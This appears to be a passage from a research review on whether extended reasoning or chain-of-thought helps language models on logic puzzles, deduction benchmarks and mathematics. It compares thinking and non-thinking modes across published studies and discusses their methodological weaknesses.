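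Ballon and colleagues took partial reasoning traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to another, usually stronger, model. When the second model was given the first 80% of such a trace on GPQA Diamond and had to answer immediately, it was right only 16.4% to 24.6% of the time, depending on the pair of models. When it could continue the reasoning first, it was right 25.5% to 50.3% of the time. So the written text can lead a model to a wrong answer as well as a right one, and further steps can often correct a mistake that a single pass can't.

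Thinking also made the models get some questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right. On GPQA Diamond, they answered 7% to 11% of questions correctly with no trace but incorrectly with the full trace. For Qwen3-8B, this happened partly because its traces often ended with a formatting command for boxed answers, which pushed the model towards option A.

### Answering with no written reasoning

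In Ballon and colleagues' experiment, the scores without a reasoning trace measure what a model can do with no written reasoning. This baseline is stricter than an ordinary no-thinking mode, in which models often reason in the visible answer, as Lei and colleagues found. The five models still scored above chance, which is 25% on GPQA Diamond and roughly 10% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options.

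Stronger models can do quite a lot in a single pass. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition mathematics problems immediately, without writing out any steps. It got 45% right, and 51% when filler such as "1 2 3 …" was placed before the answer. The gain is small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷). Earlier experiments found no such benefit in models released before 2024.

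Filler text is fixed in advance, so it can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom and thereby lengthen the chain of dependent steps. The extra 6 points probably come from the additional positions, where the layers can compute in parallel. Ballon and colleagues saw almost no benefit from random tokens, but they used smaller models, different questions and a different kind of filler, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

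Opus 4.5 is now a year old, and newer models probably solve more problems without written reasoning. A higher baseline reduces the measured gain from thinking, even if thinking works as well as ever. If a model solves 90% of a test with thinking and 45% without it, the gain is 45 points. If a successor still solves 90% with thinking but solves 70% without it, the gain is only 20 points. Two studies of the same puzzle a year apart can therefore report very different effects. A model that can track eight swaps in one pass might show no gain on a list of eight swaps but still show a large gain on a list of eighty.

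## Logic problems scored by the final answer

Thinking usually raises scores on logic problems, by almost nothing to about 30 points. The gain tends to be small when a problem is very easy or far too hard, or when the model already reasons in its visible reply. The tests in this section check only the final answer, such as the label "true", a completed grid or a list of moves. Many of the best-known findings come from changing the prompt, so they don't measure the effect of a thinking mode.

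### What prompting achieved by 2024

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, reviewed evidence from the years when models were prompted to produce a chain of thought. Of the 4,642 conference papers they searched, 110 compared chain-of-thought prompting with asking for a direct answer on the same model and test. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logical reasoning. Across all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

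The researchers also ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. Their direct prompt told each model to answer immediately, and they checked that the answer came almost at the start of the reply. This baseline is stricter than most no-thinking modes.

| Type of task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |
| Symbolic tasks, including formal logic | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
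| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| Informal reasoning about a text | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |

On FOLIO, the set of short stories with conclusions to judge, the 14 models averaged 58.1% with a direct answer and 64.7% with a chain of thought. GPT-4o rose from 62.6% to 79.8%, but Qwen 2 72B stayed at 65.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost half a point. Part of GPT-4o's rise may be due to formatting, because the scoring program could not find an answer in 12.3% of its direct replies.

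Chain of thought helped little on one set of logic problems, the scheduling puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In one puzzle, six students have to give reports over three days under a list of conditions. Chain of thought raised the average score only from 25.9% to 28.0%, and guessing among the five options would give 20%. Sprague and colleagues counted these puzzles as informal reasoning, though they are at least as formal as FOLIO. Puzzles like these often require a search, in which the solver tries an assumption, finds a contradiction and goes back. The models' chains of thought were only about 700 to 2,200 characters long, which probably left little room to search.

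To see where the gain came from on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the researchers also sorted the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. For Llama 3.1 70B, questions with an equals sign made up 10.6% of the test and accounted for 94% of the gain. The paper's headline figure is "as much as 95%", but the share ranged from 9.8% to 100% across the 14 models, with a median of about 62%. The gains themselves were small, between 1.9 and 6.0 points. Calculation was therefore the largest source of improvement for most models, but seldom the only one.

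### Writing a plan and carrying it out

A model that solves a logic problem has to understand what the premises mean and then work out what follows from them. Sprague and colleagues tried to find out which of these a chain of thought improves. They called the first part planning, and had models write the plan as a Python program for arithmetic or as logical formulas for logic problems. Execution meant getting the answer from the plan. They compared five conditions:

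- **Direct answer:** the model states the answer immediately.
- **Chain of thought:** the model reasons in ordinary language and then answers.
- **Plan, then direct answer:** the model writes the formal plan and states the answer straight after it.
- **Plan, then chain of thought:** the model writes the plan and works through it step by step.
- **Plan, then solver:** the model writes the plan, and a Python interpreter or the solver Z3 computes the answer.

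These scores are for Llama 3.1 70B. GSM8K-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers. ContextHub puts simple logical rules into everyday language. Its deductive questions ask what follows from the facts, and its abductive questions ask what caused a result.

| Condition | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub, deductive | ContextHub, abductive | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.8% | 50.0% | 58.9% | 69.5% |
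| Chain of thought | 47.8% | 67.5% | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 15.8% | 53.5% | 63.1% | 72.9% |
| Plan, then chain of thought | 49.7% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 73.9% |
| Plan, then solver | 68.0% | 91.7% | 73.9% | 70.0% |

On the arithmetic problems, writing a plan raised the score by only 3 points, working through the plan step by step added another 34, and having an interpreter run it added 18 more. The model mostly chose the right calculations but made mistakes in them. On the original GSM8K, which has smaller numbers, the interpreter had no advantage over chain of thought (94.4% against 96.1%).

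The solver did even better on ContextHub's deductive questions, scoring 91.7% against 67.5% for the chain of thought. Llama's formulas were evidently good enough to give the right answer most of the time, but its own deductions from them were much less reliable. GPT-4o mini gained 15 points on these questions from an ordinary chain of thought, and 12 from just writing a plan before its answer. For that model, most of the benefit of a chain of thought could have come from restating the premises.

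FOLIO shows no such pattern. Llama's five scores lie within 4.4 points of each other, and the solver gave no clear benefit. One reason is that Z3 could not run 16.7% of the plans, and the researchers replaced those answers with random guesses. If a third of those guesses were right, the solver got about 77% of the remaining questions right, better than any other condition, though those questions may have been easier. A quarter of GPT-4o mini's plans failed, and its score with the solver was 62.6%, slightly below the 64.0% for direct answers. FOLIO's sentences are more varied than ContextHub's, so writing usable formulas was probably the harder part.

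Sprague and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver. Their arithmetic results support this well, but the evidence from logic is weaker. The experiment also can't fully separate planning from execution, because writing a plan already gives the model extra steps before its answer. Because only the answer is scored, a plan that misstates the problem can still pass, like the faulty formula about Tweety.

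### Models that reason without being asked

Sprague and colleagues could still get a direct answer by asking for one. Models have since become much more likely to write out steps by default, as PrOntoQA, a test of simple deduction, shows. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, created the test by generating small imaginary worlds in first-order logic and translating them into English. A problem might state that every cat is a reptile, every reptile is blue and Tom is a cat, then ask whether "Tom is blue" is true or false. They found that GPT-3 and a related model usually made individual deductions correctly but had more trouble choosing which deduction to make when several were possible.

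*Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) tested nine leading models on 300 such problems, with three models from each of December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025. The problems needed one to three steps, contradicted real-world facts and included irrelevant statements. Guessing would score about 50%. The table shows how six of the models scored with a plain prompt and with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

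| Model | Date | Plain prompt | Tokens | Step-by-step prompt | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 83.0% | 2 | 75.0% | 123 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 73.3% | 88 | 86.3% | 271 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 93.3% | 300 | 93.0% | 430 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 94.3% | 1,812 | 95.7% | 1,990 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 98.7% | 214 | 98.7% | 700 |
| o3 | 2025 | 96.7% | 891 | 90.7% | 1,055 |

GPT-4 usually answered the plain prompt with just "True" or "False", while GPT-4o wrote 300 tokens. Asking GPT-4o to reason made no real difference to its score. The 2025 models had learned to think before answering, and asking them to reason barely changed their scores or lowered them.

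McGinness and Baumgartner credit thinking with the improvement between 2024 and 2025. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of thinking. These problems also leave little room for improvement, since GPT-4 had already reached 98.7% in 2023 with only 250 tokens when prompted to work backwards from the question. On deductions this short, the main change since then is that users no longer have to ask for the steps.

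McGinness and Baumgartner had three small models, with 10 to 14 billion parameters, translate PrOntoQA problems into a standard form for the Z3 solver. The models scored between 98.3% and 100%, using roughly a fifth to a third of the computation that DeepSeek-R1 needed. PrOntoQA's sentences follow a few fixed patterns, so they are much easier to translate than FOLIO's.

### Thinking on and off

Thinking can help more on puzzles that require a search. In a zebra puzzle, several people live in a row of houses, each with a different drink, pet and so on. The solver has to work out who lives where and what each person has from clues such as "the tea drinker lives directly to the left of the cat owner". On ZebraLogic, a widely used set of these puzzles, Qwen3-32B scored 88.8% in thinking mode and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 88.9%, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report*. On AutoLogi, another set of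 logic puzzles, the two models scored 87.3% and 86.3%. These scores are far above the scores from prompting on the LSAT puzzles, but the tests and models are different, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of thinking.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) compares thinking and non-thinking versions of three models on 149 puzzles that resemble well-known ones. It also counts the puzzles that each model solved in only one of the two modes, which makes it possible to calculate a 95% interval for each effect.

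| Model | Non-thinking | Thinking | Gained | Lost | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29.5% | 59.7% | 48 | 3 | +30 (22 to 38) |
| Second model | 48.3% | 58.4% | 33 | 18 | +10 (1 to 19) |
| Third model | 46.3% | 54.4% | 37 | 25 | +8 (−2 to 18) |

All three models did better with thinking, but only ChatGPT's gain is beyond reasonable doubt. The third model's small average gain is the net result of many changes in both directions, including 25 puzzles that it solved without thinking but failed with it.

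The three models scored about the same with thinking, between 54% and 60%, so their gains differ mostly because their scores without it differ. Without thinking, ChatGPT may have given shorter answers while the other two reasoned more in their visible replies. ChatGPT's two modes may also use different weights, in which case part of its 30-point gain comes from training rather than thinking.

A more recent result seems to show the opposite. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026), the "Instruct" versions of Qwen3 did better than the "Thinking" versions at solving zebra puzzles directly. But the two versions were trained differently, and the Instruct models may also have reasoned at length in their visible answers, as Marie found for one of them. The result is therefore only weak evidence that thinking itself makes a model worse at these puzzles.

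### How the gain changes with puzzle size

Zebra puzzles quickly get harder as the grid grows. With three houses and three attributes, each attribute can be ordered in 3! = 6 ways, so there are 6³ = 216 possible grids. With six houses and six attributes, there are (6!)⁶ = 720⁶, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. A good solver uses the clues to rule out most of these at once, but it usually needs more deductions for a larger grid.

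Models make more mistakes on larger grids even with thinking on. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking failed 8.5% of small ZebraLogic puzzles, 11.2% of medium ones and 21.7% of large ones. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) reports that o3-mini solved 73% of puzzles with 15 cells and 42% of those with 20 cells. Each puzzle contained five irrelevant clues, which reduced accuracy on the 20-cell puzzles by about 15 points. On an earlier benchmark, o3-mini scored 88% on puzzles of similar size. *MultiZebraLogic* attributes the whole difference to the irrelevant clues, but removing them would raise accuracy only from 42% to about 57%, so something else must also make these puzzles harder.

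To see how the gain itself changes with size, researchers have to test both modes at every size. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a thinking switch. They also compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reasoning training. Only the Claude comparison is a true ablation. The researchers, who worked at Apple, used four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

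- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is also there.
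- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked each one. The researchers analyzed 25 replies per model at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. They kept only replies in the requested format, which could bias the comparison if one mode broke the format more often.

The results fell into three ranges of difficulty. On the smallest puzzles, the models did as well or better without thinking and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, thinking gave a clear advantage. On the largest, both modes scored zero, though accuracy with thinking fell to zero at a larger puzzle size. The same three ranges appeared when both modes had the same total number of tokens, which let the non-thinking model make several attempts. This comparison is fair because the simulator can pick out a correct solution from those attempts.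 The advantage on medium-sized puzzles therefore isn't just the result of using more tokens.

Models probably do well on small puzzles without extended thinking partly because the answer is itself a sequence of steps. For example, a solution to the five-disk Tower of Hanoi is a list of 31 moves.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking traces also changed with puzzle size. On small puzzles, the model often found the solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it tended to find the correct solution late, after several wrong attempts. As puzzles approached the size where accuracy fell to zero, thinking models began to write shorter traces, even though they were mostly far below the token limit. This shortening was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

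Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. On the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, they still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. As with the arithmetic in Sprague and colleagues' experiment, the hard part seems to have been carrying out a long procedure without a mistake.

### The dispute over the collapse

The claim that reasoning models "collapse" drew quick replies. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the failures reflected the limits of the experiment. Some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, and the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the output limit.

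Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a puzzle with n pairs and a boat for k people has a solution exactly when k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three with four or more pairs, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was unsolvable, and the models scored zero on these puzzles. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Its main result on River Crossing still holds, because most models already failed with three pairs, where an 11-move solution exists.

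The argument about output limits is weaker, because most models failed before they got to nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges in the corrected version of the reply. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, so the list of moves grows from about 41,000 tokens at 12 disks to about 82,000 at 13, where it first exceeds the limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeats the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. None of the replies hit that limit, so it wasn't the main cause of failure there either.

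Lawsen also suggests that models stop early to keep their answers short, and quotes one that ended a solution "to avoid making this too long". This could explain some incomplete move lists, but it doesn't explain wrong moves near the start. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, which require 255 moves, the first mistake typically came at around move 40. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B without thinking. With seven disks, which require 127 moves, the model made 22 correct moves and then an illegal one. It continued with invalid moves and declared the puzzle solved at move 63.

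Small errors that add up, as in the example of the cups, could explain much of the sudden drop, because the solution roughly doubles in length with every disk. If a model gets each token right 99.9% of the time, regardless of the number of disks, and each move takes 10 tokens, it solves five disks about 73% of the time, eight disks about 8% and ten disks almost never.

Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this explanation by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next token. It still failed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of puzzles with the usual random sampling. Random choices are therefore not the main cause of the failures. But the most likely token can also be wrong, and those mistakes add up in the same way.

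Other results are evidence against a steady error rate. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on, got more than 100 moves right with ten disks but made its first error before move 50 with twelve. In River Crossing, it made only about four correct moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples in training.

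In one test, Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, wrote a short function that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Nearly all the attempts were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise estimate. The models evidently knew the method, or at least remembered a famous program. As in Sprague and colleagues' experiment, the models could write a plan that a computer could carry out but that they could not reliably follow themselves.

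Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure reasoning, and that using a tool would hide weaknesses in it. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Letting the model write a program makes sense if the goal is to solve the puzzle, but there is good reason to forbid it if the goal is to find out how far a model can get with written steps alone. In early 2025, models didn't get very far on these puzzles without a program.

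The sizes at which the models failed are now out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, and stronger models presumably solve larger puzzles in both modes. The three ranges may well persist at larger sizes, since any test will contain some puzzles that a model can solve without thinking and perhaps others that it can't solve at all. If they do, the average gain across all sizes will depend mostly on how many medium-sized puzzles a study includes.

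### A reasoning prompt that seemed to hurt GPT-5

*When Reasoning Collapses* (Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues, 2026), a student abstract at the AAAI conference, suggests that reasoning can make a strong model much worse at deduction. The study tested five models on ProofWriter, a dataset of problems that give some facts and rules in plain English and ask whether a statement follows. A problem's depth is the number of deductive steps it requires. For example, given that Bob is kind, that kind people are calm and that calm people are quiet, it takes two steps to conclude that Bob is quiet, so the depth is two.

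The researchers used one prompt that asked only for the final label and another that allowed intermediate steps. GPT-5 did much worse with the second prompt:

| Depth | Direct prompt | Reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 80% | 10% |
| 4 | 90% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 0% |

According to the abstract, the reversal occurs after depth two, but GPT-5 was already 40 points behind at that depth. The test also has only 100 problems across five depths, or about 20 at each, so a single problem changes a depth's score by about 5 points.

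A score of 0% is suspicious because ProofWriter has only two or three possible labels, depending on the version. Even with three, a model guessing at random would get all 20 problems wrong only about once in 3,000 tries. Two of the other models, DeepSeek-32B and GLM-4.5-Air, scored 0% at every depth from two to five with both prompts. The most likely explanation is a fault in the scoring, which reduced each reply to a single label. The program may have failed to find the label in longer replies, or the replies may have ended before giving one. The abstract attributes the failures to weak reasoning, but it doesn't report the token limits or the share of replies without a readable answer.

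Even with perfect scoring, this experiment couldn't show whether thinking helps GPT-5. The model can write a hidden trace before it responds to either prompt, so its 90% on "direct" answers at depth four may be the result of thinking. The abstract doesn't give the reasoning setting or the number of hidden tokens. The choice of prompt may change little in such a model. In McGinness and Baumgartner's PrOntoQA tests, o3 wrote an average of 891 tokens with the plain prompt and 1,055 when asked to reason step by step. Thinking was on both times, so comparing the two prompts tests the effect of about 18% more text.

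## Longer thinking, interrupted thinking and repeated attempts

Accuracy usually rises with longer thinking at first, then levels off. The longest traces often end in wrong answers, partly because hard problems lead to both long traces and mistakes. A tight token limit can make a thinking model do worse than it would without thinking. When a program can check the results, several short attempts can match one long trace while using much less compute.

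### Where the curve flattens

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) capped DeepSeek-R1's traces on GSM8K at between 64 and 1,024 tokens. When a trace hit the cap, they closed it, added the words "The answer is" and let the model finish. Without a cap, the traces averaged 1,388 tokens. On these easy word problems, capping the traces cut the output by nearly half with little loss of accuracy.

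On harder problems, the researchers set no limit on the model's thinking. They collected 50 traces for each of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME contest and sorted each problem's traces into five groups by length. Averaged over all 30 problems, accuracy rose with length, reached a peak and then fell. In multiplication, this pattern depended on difficulty. The model was always right with numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong with more than twelve, regardless of trace length. With seven to eleven digits, accuracy again rose and then fell as traces got longer. In a smaller check, Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss were also most accurate within a certain range of lengths.

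The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this inverted U as common among reasoning models. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found it mainly on questions that a model sometimes gets right. Accuracy on these questions peaked when a trace was about as long as the average correct trace, or slightly shorter. Trace length made little difference on the easiest and hardest questions.

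Marjanović and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence against longer thinking in general. A difficult problem may need a long trace, and the best length varies by problem.

### Why wrong answers have longer traces

On all three mathematics tests that Marjanović and colleagues used for this comparison, DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers had longer traces than its right ones. It would be easy to conclude that long thinking causes mistakes, but the same pattern can appear when length has no effect at all. Here is an invented test with 100 easy and 100 hard problems:

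| Problems | Tokens per trace | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 1,000 | 90 | 10 |
| 100 hard | 5,000 | 30 | 70 |

The right answers have an average trace of 2,000 tokens, and the wrong ones 4,500. Difficulty produces both the longer traces and the errors. The easy problems all have traces of the same length, and the hard ones all share a longer length, so length can't explain why the model gets one easy problem right and another wrong. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) also found longer traces behind wrong answers, in models that reason about images, and gives the same explanation.

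Comparing several traces for the same problem removes this distortion, so the inverted U is stronger evidence than a simple average. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) also controlled for the question and found that shorter traces still tended to be more accurate.

Even then, length may not be the cause. Marjanović and colleagues suggest two ways a long trace might fail. The model may start down a wrong path and keep trying until it gives up, in which case the error causes the length. Or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it while checking, and settle on another. Stopping earlier would have helped only in the second case. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, the share of failed steps in a trace predicted accuracy more consistently than length did, which suggests that length is at least partly a symptom of those failures.

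### Imposed and natural length

A better test is for researchers to set the amount of thinking themselves. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this with nine models on 200 zebra puzzles by varying the thinking budget or effort level. For comparison, they also ran the models without a set budget, collected five answers to each puzzle and ranked them from shortest to longest reasoning trace.

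With imposed budgets, accuracy rose for several models, including Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, and most of the others showed no clear trend. With natural lengths, accuracy generally fell from the shortest answer to the longest.

Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when they set their own thinking length. In the longest traces, they found models testing every possible arrangement and expressing doubt about their own deductions. But we would also expect this difference if a wrong turn early in a trace makes it longer. The imposed budgets are better evidence of what longer thinking causes, and on these puzzles they give little sign that it does harm. That evidence is imperfect, though, because the traces grew only modestly when the researchers asked for more thinking.

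### Long traces and deep deductions

The number of tokens in a trace doesn't show how far the reasoning got. *ReEfBench* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately for 25 models, counting some models' thinking and no-thinking modes as separate models. The researchers generated deduction problems from invented words so that models could not rely on knowledge of the world. A premise has a logical depth of 0, a statement that follows from the premises in one step has a depth of 1, and so on. Conclusions had depths from 3 to 11, with 100 problems at each depth.

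A language model translated each reply into formal statements, and a program then checked which of them were valid and how deep they were. The benchmark therefore scores the reasoning as well as the answer. These are some of the results for the deepest problems:

| Model | Average depth reached (of 11) | Tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 10.5 | 16,800 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 10.3 | 3,500 | 63% |
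| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 10.0 | 3,400 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no thinking | 7.8 | 1,400 | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4.8 | 6,000 | 3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 reached almost the same depth as Qwen3-235B Thinking with about a fifth of the tokens. The small DeepSeek model wrote more than Claude but reached less than half its depth. The table supports Fu and colleagues' conclusion that deep reasoning doesn't require long output, and it also shows that long output doesn't guarantee depth.

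Claude Opus 4.5 didn't get nearly as far with thinking turned off, so this comparison doesn't show that thinking is unnecessary. Claude and Qwen3 are different models, and some models need fewer words than others. The paper puts the gap in depth between recent models' long and short reasoning at under 10%, but that figure matches an average over all the problems, including shallow ones that both modes could finish. On the deepest problems, Claude got 31% further with thinking.

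Fu and colleagues also report accuracy at every depth, which shows how the gain from thinking changes as the chain of deductions gets longer:

| Depth of conclusion | Claude Opus 4.5, no thinking | Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 7 | 95% | 97% | +2 |
| 8 | 74% | 99% | +25 |
| 9 | 56% | 98% | +42 |
| 10 | 49% | 87% | +38 |
| 11 | 32% | 63% | +31 |

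This is some of the clearest evidence that thinking helps most with long chains of dependent steps. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both modes, so the gain would probably be larger against a baseline without such reasoning. For Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, the gain peaked at 17 points at depth 6 and disappeared by depth 10, where both modes mostly failed.

The paper describes building every problem backwards from a conclusion that follows from the premises, so the right answer seems always to be "true". If so, a model that gave that answer every time would score 100% on accuracy. The low scores presumably come from models that couldn't find the proof and said so. The depth measure is harder to satisfy by guessing, and for Claude it supports the same conclusion as the accuracy scores.

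### Traces cut short

In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 run out of tokens. They first measured how many tokens each model used without a limit, then allowed it 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. In one condition, the model had to answer without explicit reasoning, and in another it wrote an ordinary chain of thought.

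With tight limits, three of the four models could do better without reasoning. These are the most striking results, all from AIME problems:

| Model | Share of normal tokens | No reasoning | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 53% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% | 47% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 67% | 17% |

Grok 4.1 was the exception, scoring 83% with a chain of thought a tenth of its normal length and 97% with one at 70% of that length. The paper's percentages are consistent with a test of only 30 problems, but each gap in the table would then amount to 11 to 15 problems, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini's score without reasoning may be too high a baseline, because the model may still reason a little at its lowest setting.

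Su and colleagues suggest that an unfinished chain of reasoning leads the model to produce an ending that contradicts its earlier steps. A simpler explanation is that many replies hit the token limit before giving an answer. The paper describes no step that makes the model answer after the cut, and it doesn't report how many replies lacked an answer. In a condition that allowed reasoning only in plain-language comments, Gemini scored 0% with half its normal tokens, which missing answers would explain better than bad reasoning.

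Cutting a trace short appears less harmful in studies that do make the model answer. Marjanović and colleagues cut a good deal from traces on GSM8K with little loss, and Ballon and colleagues found that accuracy rose as a model saw more of its own trace. It can still be better to turn thinking off under a tight limit, as Nie and colleagues also found. But *Broken Chains* is weak evidence that a partial trace is itself harmful.

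The researchers used math problems with numerical answers, from GSM8K and the AIME and HMMT contests, and included no logic problems. Contest problems involve chains of deduction, so performance on long logic puzzles might suffer in a similar way. We can infer little from the results about translating a single sentence into logic, which may need a much shorter trace.

In a test closer to formal work, Gemini was limited to 30% of its normal tokens. It scored 43% when it reasoned in code and 0% when it reasoned in comments. Su and colleagues think code keeps more of its meaning when it is cut off. However, they got the answers by running the code, and a program that is cut off usually doesn't run, so the successful programs had probably finished within the limit.

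### One long attempt or several short ones

A user can run several short attempts instead of generating one long trace. Ma and colleagues compared these options on Lean proofs, using their dummy thinking block for the short attempts. They counted a problem as solved if Lean accepted any attempt.

| Test | Method | Problems solved | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | one attempt with full thinking | 34.8% | 744,000 |
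| MiniF2F | short attempts | 36.4% | 190,000 |
| ProofNet | one attempt with full thinking | 5.5% | 605,000 |
| ProofNet | short attempts | 6.9% | 146,000 |

The short attempts solved about as many problems with a quarter of the tokens, and running them in parallel cut the waiting time to about a seventh. Ma and colleagues leave open why thinking helped so little. Writing the proof may itself have provided enough step-by-step reasoning, or the 32-billion-parameter model from early 2025 may have been too weak at Lean for planning to help.

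A checker such as Lean favours repeated attempts because a single success is enough. Suppose that one long attempt costs 8,000 tokens and succeeds half the time, while a short attempt costs 2,000 tokens and succeeds a quarter of the time. For the price of the long attempt, a user can buy four short ones. If each has an independent 25% chance on every problem, at least one succeeds with probability

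1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%

The short attempts score 18 points higher than the long attempt when a checker is available to pick out a correct one. A user who has no checker and picks a short attempt at random is right only 25% of the time, half as often as with the long attempt.

The 68% depends on every problem being equally hard. Suppose instead that short attempts succeed half the time on half of the problems and never on the rest. The average is still 25%, but four attempts now solve only

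0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁴) ≈ 47%

This is slightly less than the long attempt achieves. Repeating short attempts can't help with a problem that no short attempt can solve, and a deduction with many dependent steps may be such a problem. That would fit Shojaee and colleagues' finding that thinking kept its advantage on medium-sized puzzles with equal compute.

If nothing can check the answers, voting recovers part of the benefit of repeated attempts. On the 2025 AIME problems, with up to 3,500 tokens per attempt, Ma and colleagues' short attempts included a right answer for 53.7% of problems. The best selection methods, a plain majority vote and a vote weighted by the model's confidence, each picked the right answer for only 33.3%. Voting also needs answers that can match exactly. Two correct Lean statements or solver programs may be written quite differently, so counting identical outputs would miss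 their agreement.

Another reason some of Ma and colleagues' results favour short attempts is that they compare short solutions with interrupted thinking. On AMC, an easier mathematics contest, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it when both had about 700 tokens. A full thinking trace usually runs to thousands of tokens, so the researchers had to cut it off. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking did better on a single attempt.

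### Grammars and trick questions

Thinking can also lower accuracy when the model has plenty of tokens. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases among tasks on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. One task was learning an artificial grammar, a hidden set of rules that generates strings of letters. The model saw 15 strings from a grammar and had to decide whether a new string followed the same rules. Half of the new strings did, and the other half had one wrong letter.

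The paper's best-known figure is a 36.3-point gap on 440 of these problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always thinks, scored 57.7%, and GPT-4o scored 94.0% with a direct answer. Guessing would give 50%. These are different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of thinking. A fairer comparison uses GPT-4o alone on all 4,400 problems. Its score fell 23 points, from 87.5% with a direct answer to 64.4% with a chain-of-thought prompt. The same change lowered the scores of Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B by 6 to 9 points but did not lower Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

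Liu and colleagues suggest that language is poorly suited to describing patterns like these. A model that answers directly can rely on a string's general resemblance to the 15 examples. A model that writes out its reasoning may instead state a simple rule that fits most of the examples and apply it to a string the rule doesn't cover.

In *RELIC* (2026), Petty, Hu and colleagues asked models whether strings of up to 50 symbols fit a grammar stated in the prompt. The grammars had up to 500 rules for combining symbols. The standard methods for this task try many ways of splitting the string, and the work grows with roughly the cube of its length. The best model, o3, scored 70.4%, where guessing would give 50%, and every model fell to about chance on the largest grammars.

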